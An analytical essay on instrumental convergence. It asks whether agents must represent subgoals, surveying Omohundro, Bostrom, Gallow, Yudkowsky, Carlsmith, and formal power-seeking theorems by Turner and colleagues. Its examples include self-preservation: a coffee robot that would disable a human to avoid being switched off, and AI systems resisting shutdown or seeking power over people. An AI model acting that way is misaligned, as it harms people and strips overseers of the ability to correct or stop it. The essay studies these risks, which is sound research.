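# Must an Agent Represent Subgoals for Instrumental Convergence Arguments to Apply?

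## The convergence argument and four ways of having a subgoal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same means. Suppose one agent aims to calculate the decimals of pi and another to make paperclips. Their final goals, the things they pursue for their own sake, have nothing in common, but both agents will achieve more if they keep running, and both can use more computers, energy and raw material. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence rely on this argument when they warn that a machine with a harmless-looking goal might resist shutdown or compete with humans for resources.

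Discussions of the thesis often mention subgoals. The paperclip maker, for example, is said to form the subgoal of staying in operation. Taken literally, this means that the agent contains an intermediate item between its final goal and its actions. But an agent could instead work out each action afresh from its final goal and current beliefs, without any such item. Whether the argument applies to that agent depends on what the argument claims and on what it means to have a subgoal. People use the word "subgoal" for at least four different things.

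### From many ends to the same means

Omohundro expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short conference talk on the paper, illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play without power, so actions that keep it running lead to more chess than actions that let someone unplug it. A system that picks actions by their results will therefore pick the ones that keep it running. The same argument applies to space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because having more of them helps achieve almost any goal.

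Little in this argument depends on how the robot works inside. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. In the talk, he does want the system to have its utility function, the scale on which it scores outcomes, written down inside it. A system that can foresee its own later modifications has to make its present goals clear, or the later versions may not serve them. He does not require the system to write down the means to those goals.

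Omohundro's later wording only sometimes suggests that an agent represents subgoals. Returning to the chess robot, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, wrote that maximizing expected utility "will cause the creation of the instrumental subgoal" of not letting anyone unplug it, which sounds as if the agent adds an explicit subgoal. (To maximize expected utility is to choose the action whose possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, score best.) Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, instead stated each drive as a conditional. One says that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. Others cover staying switched on, keeping the goal, making copies of oneself and improving one's algorithms. Each consists of a goal, a fact about what leads to what, and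 an action to take, with no mention of a subgoal. Omohundro extends the logic to companies, insect hives and bacteria. Hardly anyone would say that a bacterium has a list of subgoals, though it is also doubtful that a bacterium reasons through the conditional.

Bostrom states the thesis more carefully. Some things are such that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, across a wide range of final goals and of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

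- Self-preservation. If a goal reaches into the future, an agent that is still around then can usually do something for it.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals. An agent that still has the goal tomorrow is more likely to act on it tomorrow.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information tend to make for better decisions.
- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values.
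- Resource acquisition. With mature technology an agent could put matter, energy, space and time to almost any use.

Each item has exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may also find no resources worth pursuing if competitors have already secured all those within reach. Even where a convergent reason does apply, we can predict that the agent will pursue the thing in question, but it is much harder to predict how, because a very capable agent may find ways that no human would think of.

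Two of Bostrom's remarks bear directly on subgoals. First, his argument for goal-content integrity covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will "routinely want to change its subgoals" as it learns more, so a subgoal in his sense is something the agent revises whenever the facts call for it. Second, he says that more intelligent agents are easier to predict from their instrumental reasons because they are more likely to recognize those reasons. To recognize a reason, the agent has to notice that a fact bears on its goal, which requires more than the fact being true but much less than a standing desire.

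In a footnote, Bostrom calls Omohundro's word "drive" short and evocative but misleading, because it suggests that instrumental goals act on an AI as psychological drives act on people, through a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. His example is filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent means in modern societies because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things a person might want to do. Yet one would not normally say that a typical person has a drive to file a tax return. People file because they can see what would happen if they didn't, and they would presumably stop if the government abolished the tax. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same observation about air travellers, who need no special urge to buy plane tickets.

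### Valuable to have, rational to pursue

Bostrom's formulation contains an implicit inference from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the two in *Instrumental Divergence*. The "convergent instrumental value thesis" is that power, technology, resources and so on would likely be valuable for a superintelligent agent to have. The instrumental convergence thesis itself is that it will likely be rational for the agent to pursue them.

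The first claim does not establish the second. Being a billionaire might well serve Gallow's ends, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the wealth, and the attempt would probably fail anyway. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible could spend time gathering resources or improving its own mind, but that would delay the milk. Whether a pursuit is rational depends on its costs, its risks and the alternatives, none of which can be inferred from the value of success.

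Only the bolder of the two claims predicts behaviour, but Gallow thinks the common phrase "the AI will be incentivised to" do something hides the gap, since it can express either claim. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim and then proceeds as if they had established a bolder one.

Some people reply that the gap closes because a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology with very few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to work without knowing. This seems right as an answer to the blanket reply, but it is incomplete. Whatever an agent wants, an hour or a unit of energy spent on one thing is unavailable for anything else, and a more capable agent needs less time and energy for the same result. Pursuing resources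 and technology is therefore worthwhile more often for a more capable agent, though not always.

The Arbital article accepts the convergence thesis but gives much the same warning as Gallow. For someone who wants to get to San Francisco, buying a $20,000 ticket is better than staying at home but worse than buying a $400 ticket from another seller. To show that a strategy is convergent, we must therefore show that for most goals no strategy outside it would do better. Strategies described very generally pass this test more easily. "Acquire resources" has few plausible rivals, while "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" has many.

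Philosophers still dispute how much of the thesis holds after these corrections. Gallow models an agent whose desires are drawn at random and finds a few biases, including one towards preserving its desires, but not most of the items on Bostrom's list. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which the milk robot has almost no chance of gaining.

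Whether money would be useful to an agent does not depend on what goes on in the agent's head, but whether the agent will pursue money depends heavily on how it makes its choices. An agent that evaluates each opportunity afresh will pass up wealth when getting it would require too great a sacrifice, as Gallow does. An agent that has stored the conclusion "money is worth having" and acts on it without re-examining it might pursue that wealth anyway.

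### One errand, four subgoals

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an errand that helps distinguish the senses of "subgoal". A shopper wants chocolate, and a supermarket a mile's drive away has some. To drive there, the shopper must get into the car, which requires opening the door, which requires the car keys. So the shopper puts the keys in a pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The shopper takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza.

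In one sense, having the keys was a subgoal before the shopper thought about it. The chocolate was in the supermarket and the car outside was locked, so having the keys would help. This makes it a useful intermediate state, meaning a state of the world that helps to reach a goal whether or not any agent has noticed. Its usefulness depends on the wish for chocolate and on the roads, the lock and the stock on the shelves. Even a sleeping shopper has thousands of useful intermediate states. Gallow's first thesis, which concerns value, is about states of this kind.

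When the shopper starts to plan, the keys become a considered subgoal, an intermediate state that a planner picks out while working out a plan and need not keep afterwards. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes one way to find such subgoals, called backward chaining. The planner starts from the outcome it wants, works out what would bring that about, then what would bring that about in turn, and continues until it reaches something it can do now. When the shopper hears on the radio that the chocolate is gone, there is no longer any reason to drive, and so no reason to get to the car or find the keys, and the shopper drops all these subgoals together.

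A considered subgoal also inherits limits from the goal it serves. The shopper needs to get into the car but would not rip the door off with a steam shovel. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* makes this point with a cook who goes to the shops for cocoa powder to make a cake. If the cook cares only about the cake, it doesn't matter whether the oven melts ten minutes after the baking is done, but it matters very much if the oven melts just after the cocoa arrives, because the cake still has to be baked. The essay takes this as a reason to hope that instrumental goals are safer than final ones. This section needs only the smaller point that the cook cares about getting the cocoa exactly as far as it helps with the cake.

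Now suppose that the shopper has run this errand a few hundred times and no longer reasons about car locks, but never leaves the house without the keys. Having the keys has become a stored subgoal. A stored subgoal is an intermediate state, or its value, that an agent keeps in memory and reuses without deriving it again from the final goal. Programmers call this caching. A program saves the result of a calculation and looks it up next time, which is faster than recalculating but gives a wrong answer if the facts have changed. When a friend offers to drive, the shopper still pockets the keys, which does no harm, and puts them back if the friend points out that they are unnecessary. Yudkowsky's essay treats instrumental value in general as a shortcut of this kind, which a sensible planner sometimes has to discard to work out the actual expected utility.

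A different shopper hears about the earthquake, has no other errand to run, and knows the keys will open nothing of interest today, but still wants them enough to give up a little chocolate to keep them. The keys are now an independently valued subgoal, a former means that the agent pursues even where it no longer serves the final goal. The essay treats a similar case as comic, since nobody opens car doors all day for fear that, without a fundamental desire to open them, they would be stuck outside. But such subgoals do exist, and Arbital's example is human curiosity. Learning useful facts helped our ancestors reproduce, and natural selection gave people a separate desire to find things out. An agent that only calculated would instead have estimated the value of each fact in advance.

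Curiosity also shows that a subgoal need not pass through the four senses in stages. Natural selection, which does not plan, made humans curious over many generations, without any ancestor reasoning that curiosity would lead to more descendants, storing that conclusion and then coming to value curiosity for itself. Trained machines might acquire habits in a similar way. If programmers keep adding computing power to a system, and its goals are then better achieved, training could reinforce whatever behaviour preceded the addition. Arbital notes that this could have much the same result as reasoning about the value of computing power. The system would habitually favour a convergent means without ever having considered it as one.

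On an ordinary morning, the person who plans, the person who acts from habit and the person who loves keys all walk to the car with keys in their pockets, and someone watching could not tell them apart.

Arbital's article on consequentialist cognition lists what we assume when we infer that a paperclip maximizer would improve its own mind if it could. The agent can forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, and it forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself. It ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and it outputs the action that it predicts will lead to more. The list does not include memory for subgoals. These assumptions may be enough to conclude that an agent will take a convergent means when it sees that doing so is best. It is much less clear that they are enough to conclude that an agent will keep gathering resources after they have stopped being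 useful, or that someone who examined the system could find the wish for resources before it acted. We therefore need to ask which of the four kinds of subgoal the argument requires for each of its conclusions.

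## How a planner without stored subgoals reaches the same means

An agent can take a convergent means without stored subgoals if it recognizes that doing so is best. A recomputing planner, which works out each action afresh from its final goal and current beliefs, needs only a few simple parts to do this. Readers can work through the smallest examples by hand.

### A decision system with no place for means

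Yudkowsky sets out the barest planner of this kind in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone's sister has pneumonia, and that person must decide whether to give her penicillin. The decision system has four parts:

- A list of outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies.
- A list of actions: give penicillin, or don't.
- A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Here it is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies.
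- A conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome for each action. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3.

The system then computes the expected utility of each action a, summing over all outcomes o, and picks the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

Giving penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 0.3, so the system gives the drug.

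The system's utility function assigns no value to penicillin. Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility belongs to actions, and Yudkowsky keeps the two separate, like data types in a strictly typed programming language. English blurs the distinction because people use the same verb for wanting to give a sister penicillin and wanting her to live. If we swap the probabilities so that the drug lowers her chances, the system withholds it, even though its utility function hasn't changed.

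Instrumental value disappears because every action leads directly to its outcome. When someone throws a rock to knock an apple off a branch, the system has entries for the throw and for the apple on the ground. It has none for the rock's flight or the blow to the branch, so no intermediate event can have a value.

In practice, though, an agent can work out these probabilities only by representing how one event leads to another. Suppose that a state B regularly leads to C, however B came about. A planner that wants C can look for a suitable B and then for an action that leads to B, instead of checking whether each possible action leads to C. B is now a considered subgoal, so instrumental value reappears. Yudkowsky calls this value "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans".

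Being in the car usually leads to reaching the supermarket, so the shopper looks for a way into the car. This regularity fails when the shopper uses a steam shovel to rip the door off. If being in the car had a fixed value of its own, ripping the door off would earn that value as fully as using the keys. A planner that traces the action's effects all the way to the chocolate predicts that the wrecked car won't reach the supermarket. Treating being in the car as valuable in itself is what programmers call a leaky abstraction, a simplification that works until a detail it hides starts to matter.

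Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had earlier described a whole design on these lines, the "cleanly causal goal system". One can view such a system as containing only decisions, final goals and beliefs. Its subgoals are just beliefs about which events lead to which, and a means is desirable to the degree that it leads to the final goal. In Yudkowsky's worked example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A therefore has a desirability of 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. If one of A's consequences then becomes less desirable and the difference shrinks to 10.06, E's desirability drops to 8.35 without the system making a separate decision about E.

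Desirability does not pass along every chain of links. C may normally lead to B, and B to A, even though C never leads to A, as with the steam shovel, the car and the supermarket. A system that passed desirability back one link at a time, without checking the whole route, would wrongly seek the steam shovel. Yudkowsky holds that, with enough computing power, one could always eliminate subgoals and predict separately how well each action would fulfil the final goal.

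Yudkowsky recommended a cleanly causal goal system for safety. He argued that programmers who want an AI to improve itself should have it value self-improvement only because a more capable AI could do more for people, not as an additional final goal. This design stops a means from acquiring value of its own, but the system will still choose convergent means such as self-improvement when they are the best way to achieve its final goal, whether that goal is human welfare or paperclips.

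### Three agents and a workshop

Imagine a building with two doors at the start. One opens into a workshop, where three further doors lead to rooms A, B and C. The other opens onto a corridor that leads only to room D. Nobody can go back through a door. If we build four agents that each want to reach a different room, three of them will have to go through the workshop. Entering the workshop is a convergent means for these four goals because of the building's layout and our choice of goals. If we had built ten agents that all wanted to reach D, they would all have taken the corridor.

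Now take three agents with the same final goal, room B, and different ways of choosing.

The enumerator lists all four complete sequences of actions: the workshop followed by door A, B or C, and the side door followed by D. It runs each through its world model, a map of the building, and scores it 1 if it ends in B and 0 otherwise. Only "workshop, then door B" scores 1, so the enumerator enters the workshop and erases its calculations. Inside, it lists the three remaining options and picks door B. Between decisions it holds only the map, its goal and its present position. While deciding, it also holds the sequences and their scores, but no score for the workshop itself.

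The backward reasoner starts from room B and finds that a door in the workshop leads there. It then looks for a way into the workshop and finds a door that it can open now. During this search it briefly represents "be in the workshop" as something to bring about, which is a considered subgoal. It can erase this subgoal as soon as it has entered the workshop, then search again from there to find door B. Between decisions, its memory holds the same things as the enumerator's.

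The table follower has no map and does no reasoning. It has a table of eight rows, each giving the action to take for a particular place and goal. Four rows cover the start, three the workshop and one the corridor. The row for "start, goal B" reads "enter the workshop", so the table follower enters it. No row records that the workshop is worth reaching, but the rows still reflect the layout of the building, because they were worked out from it, either by a person or through trial and error.

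So all three agents take the same first step. All three would also take the side door if their goal were D, so none of them prefers workshops in general. But they behave differently when the facts change. Suppose builders move the door to room B from the workshop to the corridor, and someone tells the agents. The enumerator and the backward reasoner correct their maps and take the side door. The table follower has no map to correct, so it will keep walking into the workshop until someone rewrites its rows.

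Eight rows are enough for this building, but a table needs a row for every combination of situation and goal. If twenty yes-or-no facts could affect the choice, the table must cover more than a million situations for each goal. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that with enough entries, a program that stores the table is longer than one that computes the answers, even with the most efficient encoding. The enumerator has a similar difficulty because the number of sequences multiplies with every step. With ten possible acts at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten acts. Considering subgoals can avoid most of that work, but all three methods give the same answer where they are feasible.

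### No separate drive

Arbital illustrates the general point with air travel. Passengers buy a ticket because they expect that particular purchase to take them where they want to go. It would be a mistake to infer from the fact that nobody can board without a ticket that everyone on board enjoys buying them. Someone who reasoned this way would expect passengers to probably buy another ticket if offered one, but most people who have just arrived at their destination will turn it down.

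A chess program that always plays the move most likely to lead to checkmate will protect its pawns in most positions, because pawns usually help it win. It will give one up when that helps more. An onlooker who notices that the program rarely gives away its pawns could make a similar mistake, concluding that it must have a drive to protect them and expecting it to keep a pawn even when sacrificing the pawn would force checkmate. Arbital adds that modern programs are too strong for a human to catch them protecting pawns more than winning requires. Anyone who could see such a bias would know how to improve on the program's moves.

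The chess example is better evidence about behaviour than about what is inside the program. It shows that a program can protect its pawns without storing a value for them, but not whether a given program stores one. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, judged positions partly by counting pieces, as Yudkowsky notes, although pieces have no value in chess apart from their use in winning. It needed this kind of estimate because it could not follow every line of play to the end of the game. A program can therefore store a value for pawns and still sacrifice them.

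Arbital points out that an agent's utility function need not contain a separate term for resources, even if acquiring resources is a convergent means. Such a term could even interfere with the agent's main goal. A paperclip maximizer that also valued its metal for its own sake would have some reason to keep it instead of making it into paperclips.

Stuart Russell argued the same point with fellow AI researchers Yann LeCun and Tony Zador in a public exchange recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell says that the optimal solution is to press the button, although nobody has given the robot a survival instinct. Suppose the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot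 off and nothing else can go wrong. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better only because it makes delivery more likely.

If pressing the button also carried a 2% risk of breaking the robot, the robot would do better to leave the human alone. Zador raised a similar objection, that killing humans invites retaliation and would rarely be optimal. Russell replied that killing was optimal in the problem as stated. Zador had also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid.

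LeCun replied instead that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is right for a recomputing planner with that goal, since being switched off can no longer affect the delivery. But it also follows from Russell's argument, in which the robot has a reason to stay on only because the delivery depends on it, and not because of a survival instinct that would outlast the errand. LeCun's reply also does little to address concerns about goals that never finish, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee.

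LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives. His evidence was that non-social animals such as orangutans do not try to dominate others, but orangutans may have little to gain from doing so. His claim may be true of animals, but it does not hold for the four-part system. If shutdown guarantees that the system will fail to deliver the coffee, and delivering the coffee is its only objective, then avoiding shutdown matters exactly as much as delivering the coffee.

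### What the agent still needs

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), also defines a dangerous system independently of mechanism. The paper is about AI systems that might seek power over people because power helps with most objectives. Besides advanced capabilities, such a system needs agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means that the system uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries those plans out. Strategic awareness means that those models represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real world.

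Carlsmith requires only that a system do something close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour as we would a planner's. It could search through sequences of actions or reason backward from the goal, for example. Carlsmith does not require a particular algorithm or form of representation, and the system need not have an explicit objective function or maximize expected utility. By this standard the table follower is a doubtful case, because treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour only until the builders arrive.

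The agent's model must still contain the relevant causal link, and the agent must use that link in choosing. If we erase the door between the workshop and room B from the enumerator's map, every sequence scores 0, and the enumerator has no more reason to enter the workshop than the corridor, even though the workshop is as useful as before. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an agentic planner but not as strategically aware, because its models cover only the Go board. Losing power in the middle of a game would stop AlphaGo from winning, but it cannot take that into account. Arbital similarly observes that a program will see more computing power as useful only if it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more computing power.

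An agent can also have a perfect map and not use it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. In our building, it would take the side door whatever its goal, because S comes before W. In Carlsmith's more realistic case, a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is engaging in agentic planning only if it produces the plan to choose actions that promote its own objectives.

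### How much a capable agent must know

A mathematical result gives us reason to expect capable agents to have the necessary causal information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, regardless of its architecture or training.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time, and that an agent can get from any state to any other. Our building would meet this last condition only if its doors opened both ways. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of targets, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such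 sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of targets in its longest sequence.

The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error has an upper limit:

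|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth at depth 101 and within 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore know their environment more precisely.

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets to estimate probabilities in its environment. Suppose that a sticky door opens on 70% of attempts. We give the agent the goal of trying the door ten times and winning a bet on the number of successes. Its first action commits it to either "at most r" or "more than r". When r is 6, "more than six" is the better bet, with a 65% chance of winning. When r is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r rises from 6 to 7, and an observer who sees this switch can infer that the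 door opens about 70% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

Richens and colleagues call the targets in a sequence "sub-goals", but these are parts of the task that someone gives the agent. The theorem does not show that the agent adds intermediate targets of its own. It also does not apply to agents that care only about the state immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not know the transition probabilities, and that nobody can recover them from its behaviour. Such an agent would also have no reason to enter the workshop on the way to somewhere else.

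Real agents rarely meet such a demanding standard of competence, so Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents that all failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

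In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses by a fixed rule from its current state and goal, it will fall below any given standard of competence on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore replaced the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal with the assumption that it is competent at goals that depend on a single transition. An agent that does well on those goals must have an accurate estimate of that transition, even if it is badly wrong about the rest of the world. This result suits the convergence argument better, because a robot can know very little about its surroundings and still have a reason to avoid shutdown, as long as it knows that being switched off would keep it from delivering the coffee.

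None of these results shows that the agent plans with the information. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model in any particular way. A huge table listing a good action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the rows for the bets, even though an agent following the table would never use those probabilities.

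### Does the map already contain subgoals?

Someone might object that a planner that needs a map also has subgoals. The enumerator's map shows that the workshop leads to room B, and its final goal is to be in room B, which together imply that the workshop is worth reaching. Yudkowsky defines subgoals as beliefs about what leads to what, so on this view the recomputing planner had subgoals all along.

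Research on causal models adds some weight to the objection. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition behind an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. If an agent can keep control of some quantity despite all sorts of disturbances, it must have learned what directly influences that quantity, then what influences those influences, and so on up the causal chain. Such an agent therefore has information about every intermediate cause that matters to its goal.

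The map does contain the information, as the objection says, but it shows the corridor in as much detail as the workshop, and it stays the same when the agent's goal changes from B to D. Similarly, a railway timetable lists every station where a passenger could change trains, but not where a particular passenger intends to change. To form a subgoal, an agent has to combine the map with a goal and pick out the workshop as something to bring about. The backward reasoner does this, while the enumerator only scores complete sequences and never works out what the workshop is useful for.

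We could even take the workshop off the map. Suppose the enumerator has only a list of the four sequences and the room where each one ends, as in the four-part system, where actions lead straight to outcomes. The list includes the action of opening the workshop door but not the state of being in the workshop, and the enumerator still opens that door. For a large building, such a list would be too long to use, so practical agents will nearly always represent intermediate states. Representing them saves effort, but the argument for convergence does not depend on it.

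If we call the enumerator's belief about the workshop a subgoal, then having a subgoal does not imply any tendency to keep it. When the builders move the door to room B, one correction to the map removes the subgoal. If the agent had instead stored a value for being in the workshop, that value would remain after the correction until the agent recalculated it.

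## What the formal theorems assume about the agent

In the building from the last section, entering the workshop served three of the four possible goals. Researchers have turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about large classes of agents, environments and goals. Each theorem defines its agent, and none of the definitions requires the agent to represent the means it takes. The theorems differ in what else they require, and one covers agents that choose at random.

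### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. A Markov decision process has states, actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R gives each state a numerical reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted reward.

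Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If V*(s, γ) is the total that an optimal policy earns from state s, then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

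Suppose we give every place in the building an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an agent stays for good in whichever room it enters. From the workshop it can choose the best of three rooms, whose reward averages 3/4. From the corridor it can only go to D, whose reward averages 1/2. The workshop therefore has a POWER of 3/4 and the corridor 1/2, whatever the discount rate.

By definition, an action "seeks" POWER compared with another if it leads to states with more POWER on average. The theorist calculates this by averaging over many reward functions, but an agent that wants to reach room B has only one reward function and doesn't need the calculation. It seeks POWER by entering the workshop even if it has no concept of power.

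Turner and colleagues then ask which action is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose that only the final room matters and D has the highest reward. If we swap D's reward with A's, B's or C's, the agent should enter the workshop instead of the corridor. So for every assignment of rewards that favours the corridor, three others favour the workshop. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of assignments we can make by shuffling its rewards among the states. By "most", Turner and colleagues mean at least half of each orbit. At least as many members of an orbit favour one action as favour another if, by swapping some states, we can turn every future that the second action offers into one that the first offers.

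The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues proved that, if there are other states where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown. The same is true of any other state where the agent could stay forever, such as a particular spot on the floor where a robot might idle. A robot can pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, but it has to avoid shutdown altogether because it could never leave.

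The agent in these theorems is just an optimal policy. It doesn't matter how anyone found the policy or what computes it, so even the table follower qualifies if every action in its table is optimal. However, the theorems make the strong assumption that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment and never makes a mistake.

POWER can also be a poor guide to what most agents will do, because it averages value across reward functions rather than counting how many make each option best. Suppose one path is worth 10 under a tenth of reward functions and nothing under the rest, while another is worth 0.5 under all of them. The first path is worth more on average, but the second is worth more under nine out of ten reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions.

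### Decision procedures that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They start with a simplified game of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. Suppose that an agent picks the ending with the highest utility, and that the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

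| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

The agent chooses death in two rows and survives in four. We can turn each row where it chooses death into two rows where it survives, by swapping the utility of death with that of the cherry or with that of the apple.

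To generalize this, Turner and Tadepalli consider any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter θ, such as a utility function. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome in the set X. Here, let A contain only death and let B contain the cherry and the apple. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation φ, a fixed way of shuffling θ, turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B:

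if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ)

Turner and Tadepalli proved that if n permutations can each retarget a procedure from A to B within an orbit, the orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A. The result requires that the procedure accepts every permuted parameter and that no two of these parameters are the same, even if they come from different starting points.

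The proof only involves counting. Suppose k parameters in an orbit favour A. Applying n permutations to each gives nk parameters that are all different, all allowed, and all favour B, so at least nk parameters favour B. In the Pac-Man table, k and n are both 2, which gives the four rows where the agent survives.

Plans and goals don't appear in the proof, so it also covers very simple procedures. One ignores its parameter and picks one of the three endings at random, so it chooses survival with probability 2/3. Since no parameter favours death, there is nothing to retarget and the condition holds trivially. Another procedure receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number makes it choose survival, so survival has a majority of five to one.

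A procedure that always chooses death fails the condition, because shuffling its parameter never changes its choice. But a procedure that always chooses the cherry would pass, for the same trivial reason as the random one. The condition therefore does not distinguish agents that pursue goals from agents that don't.

This makes the theorem very general, and it clearly requires no subgoals. For the same reason, it cannot explain why any particular agent acts as it does. A planner that likes cherries best avoids the ghost because it would lose the cherry if it died, whereas the random chooser avoids the ghost two times out of three by chance. Omohundro and Bostrom explain an agent's behaviour by its expectation that staying in operation will serve its goal. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem instead gives the proportion of parameters that lead to a certain behaviour, whatever the cause.

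### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. A procedure that picks one of these five actions at random will choose something other than "down" 80% of the time. A procedure that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose something other than "down" for at least four times as many reward functions as it chooses "down". The same is true of a simple learner that tries out the actions and settles on the one that seems best.

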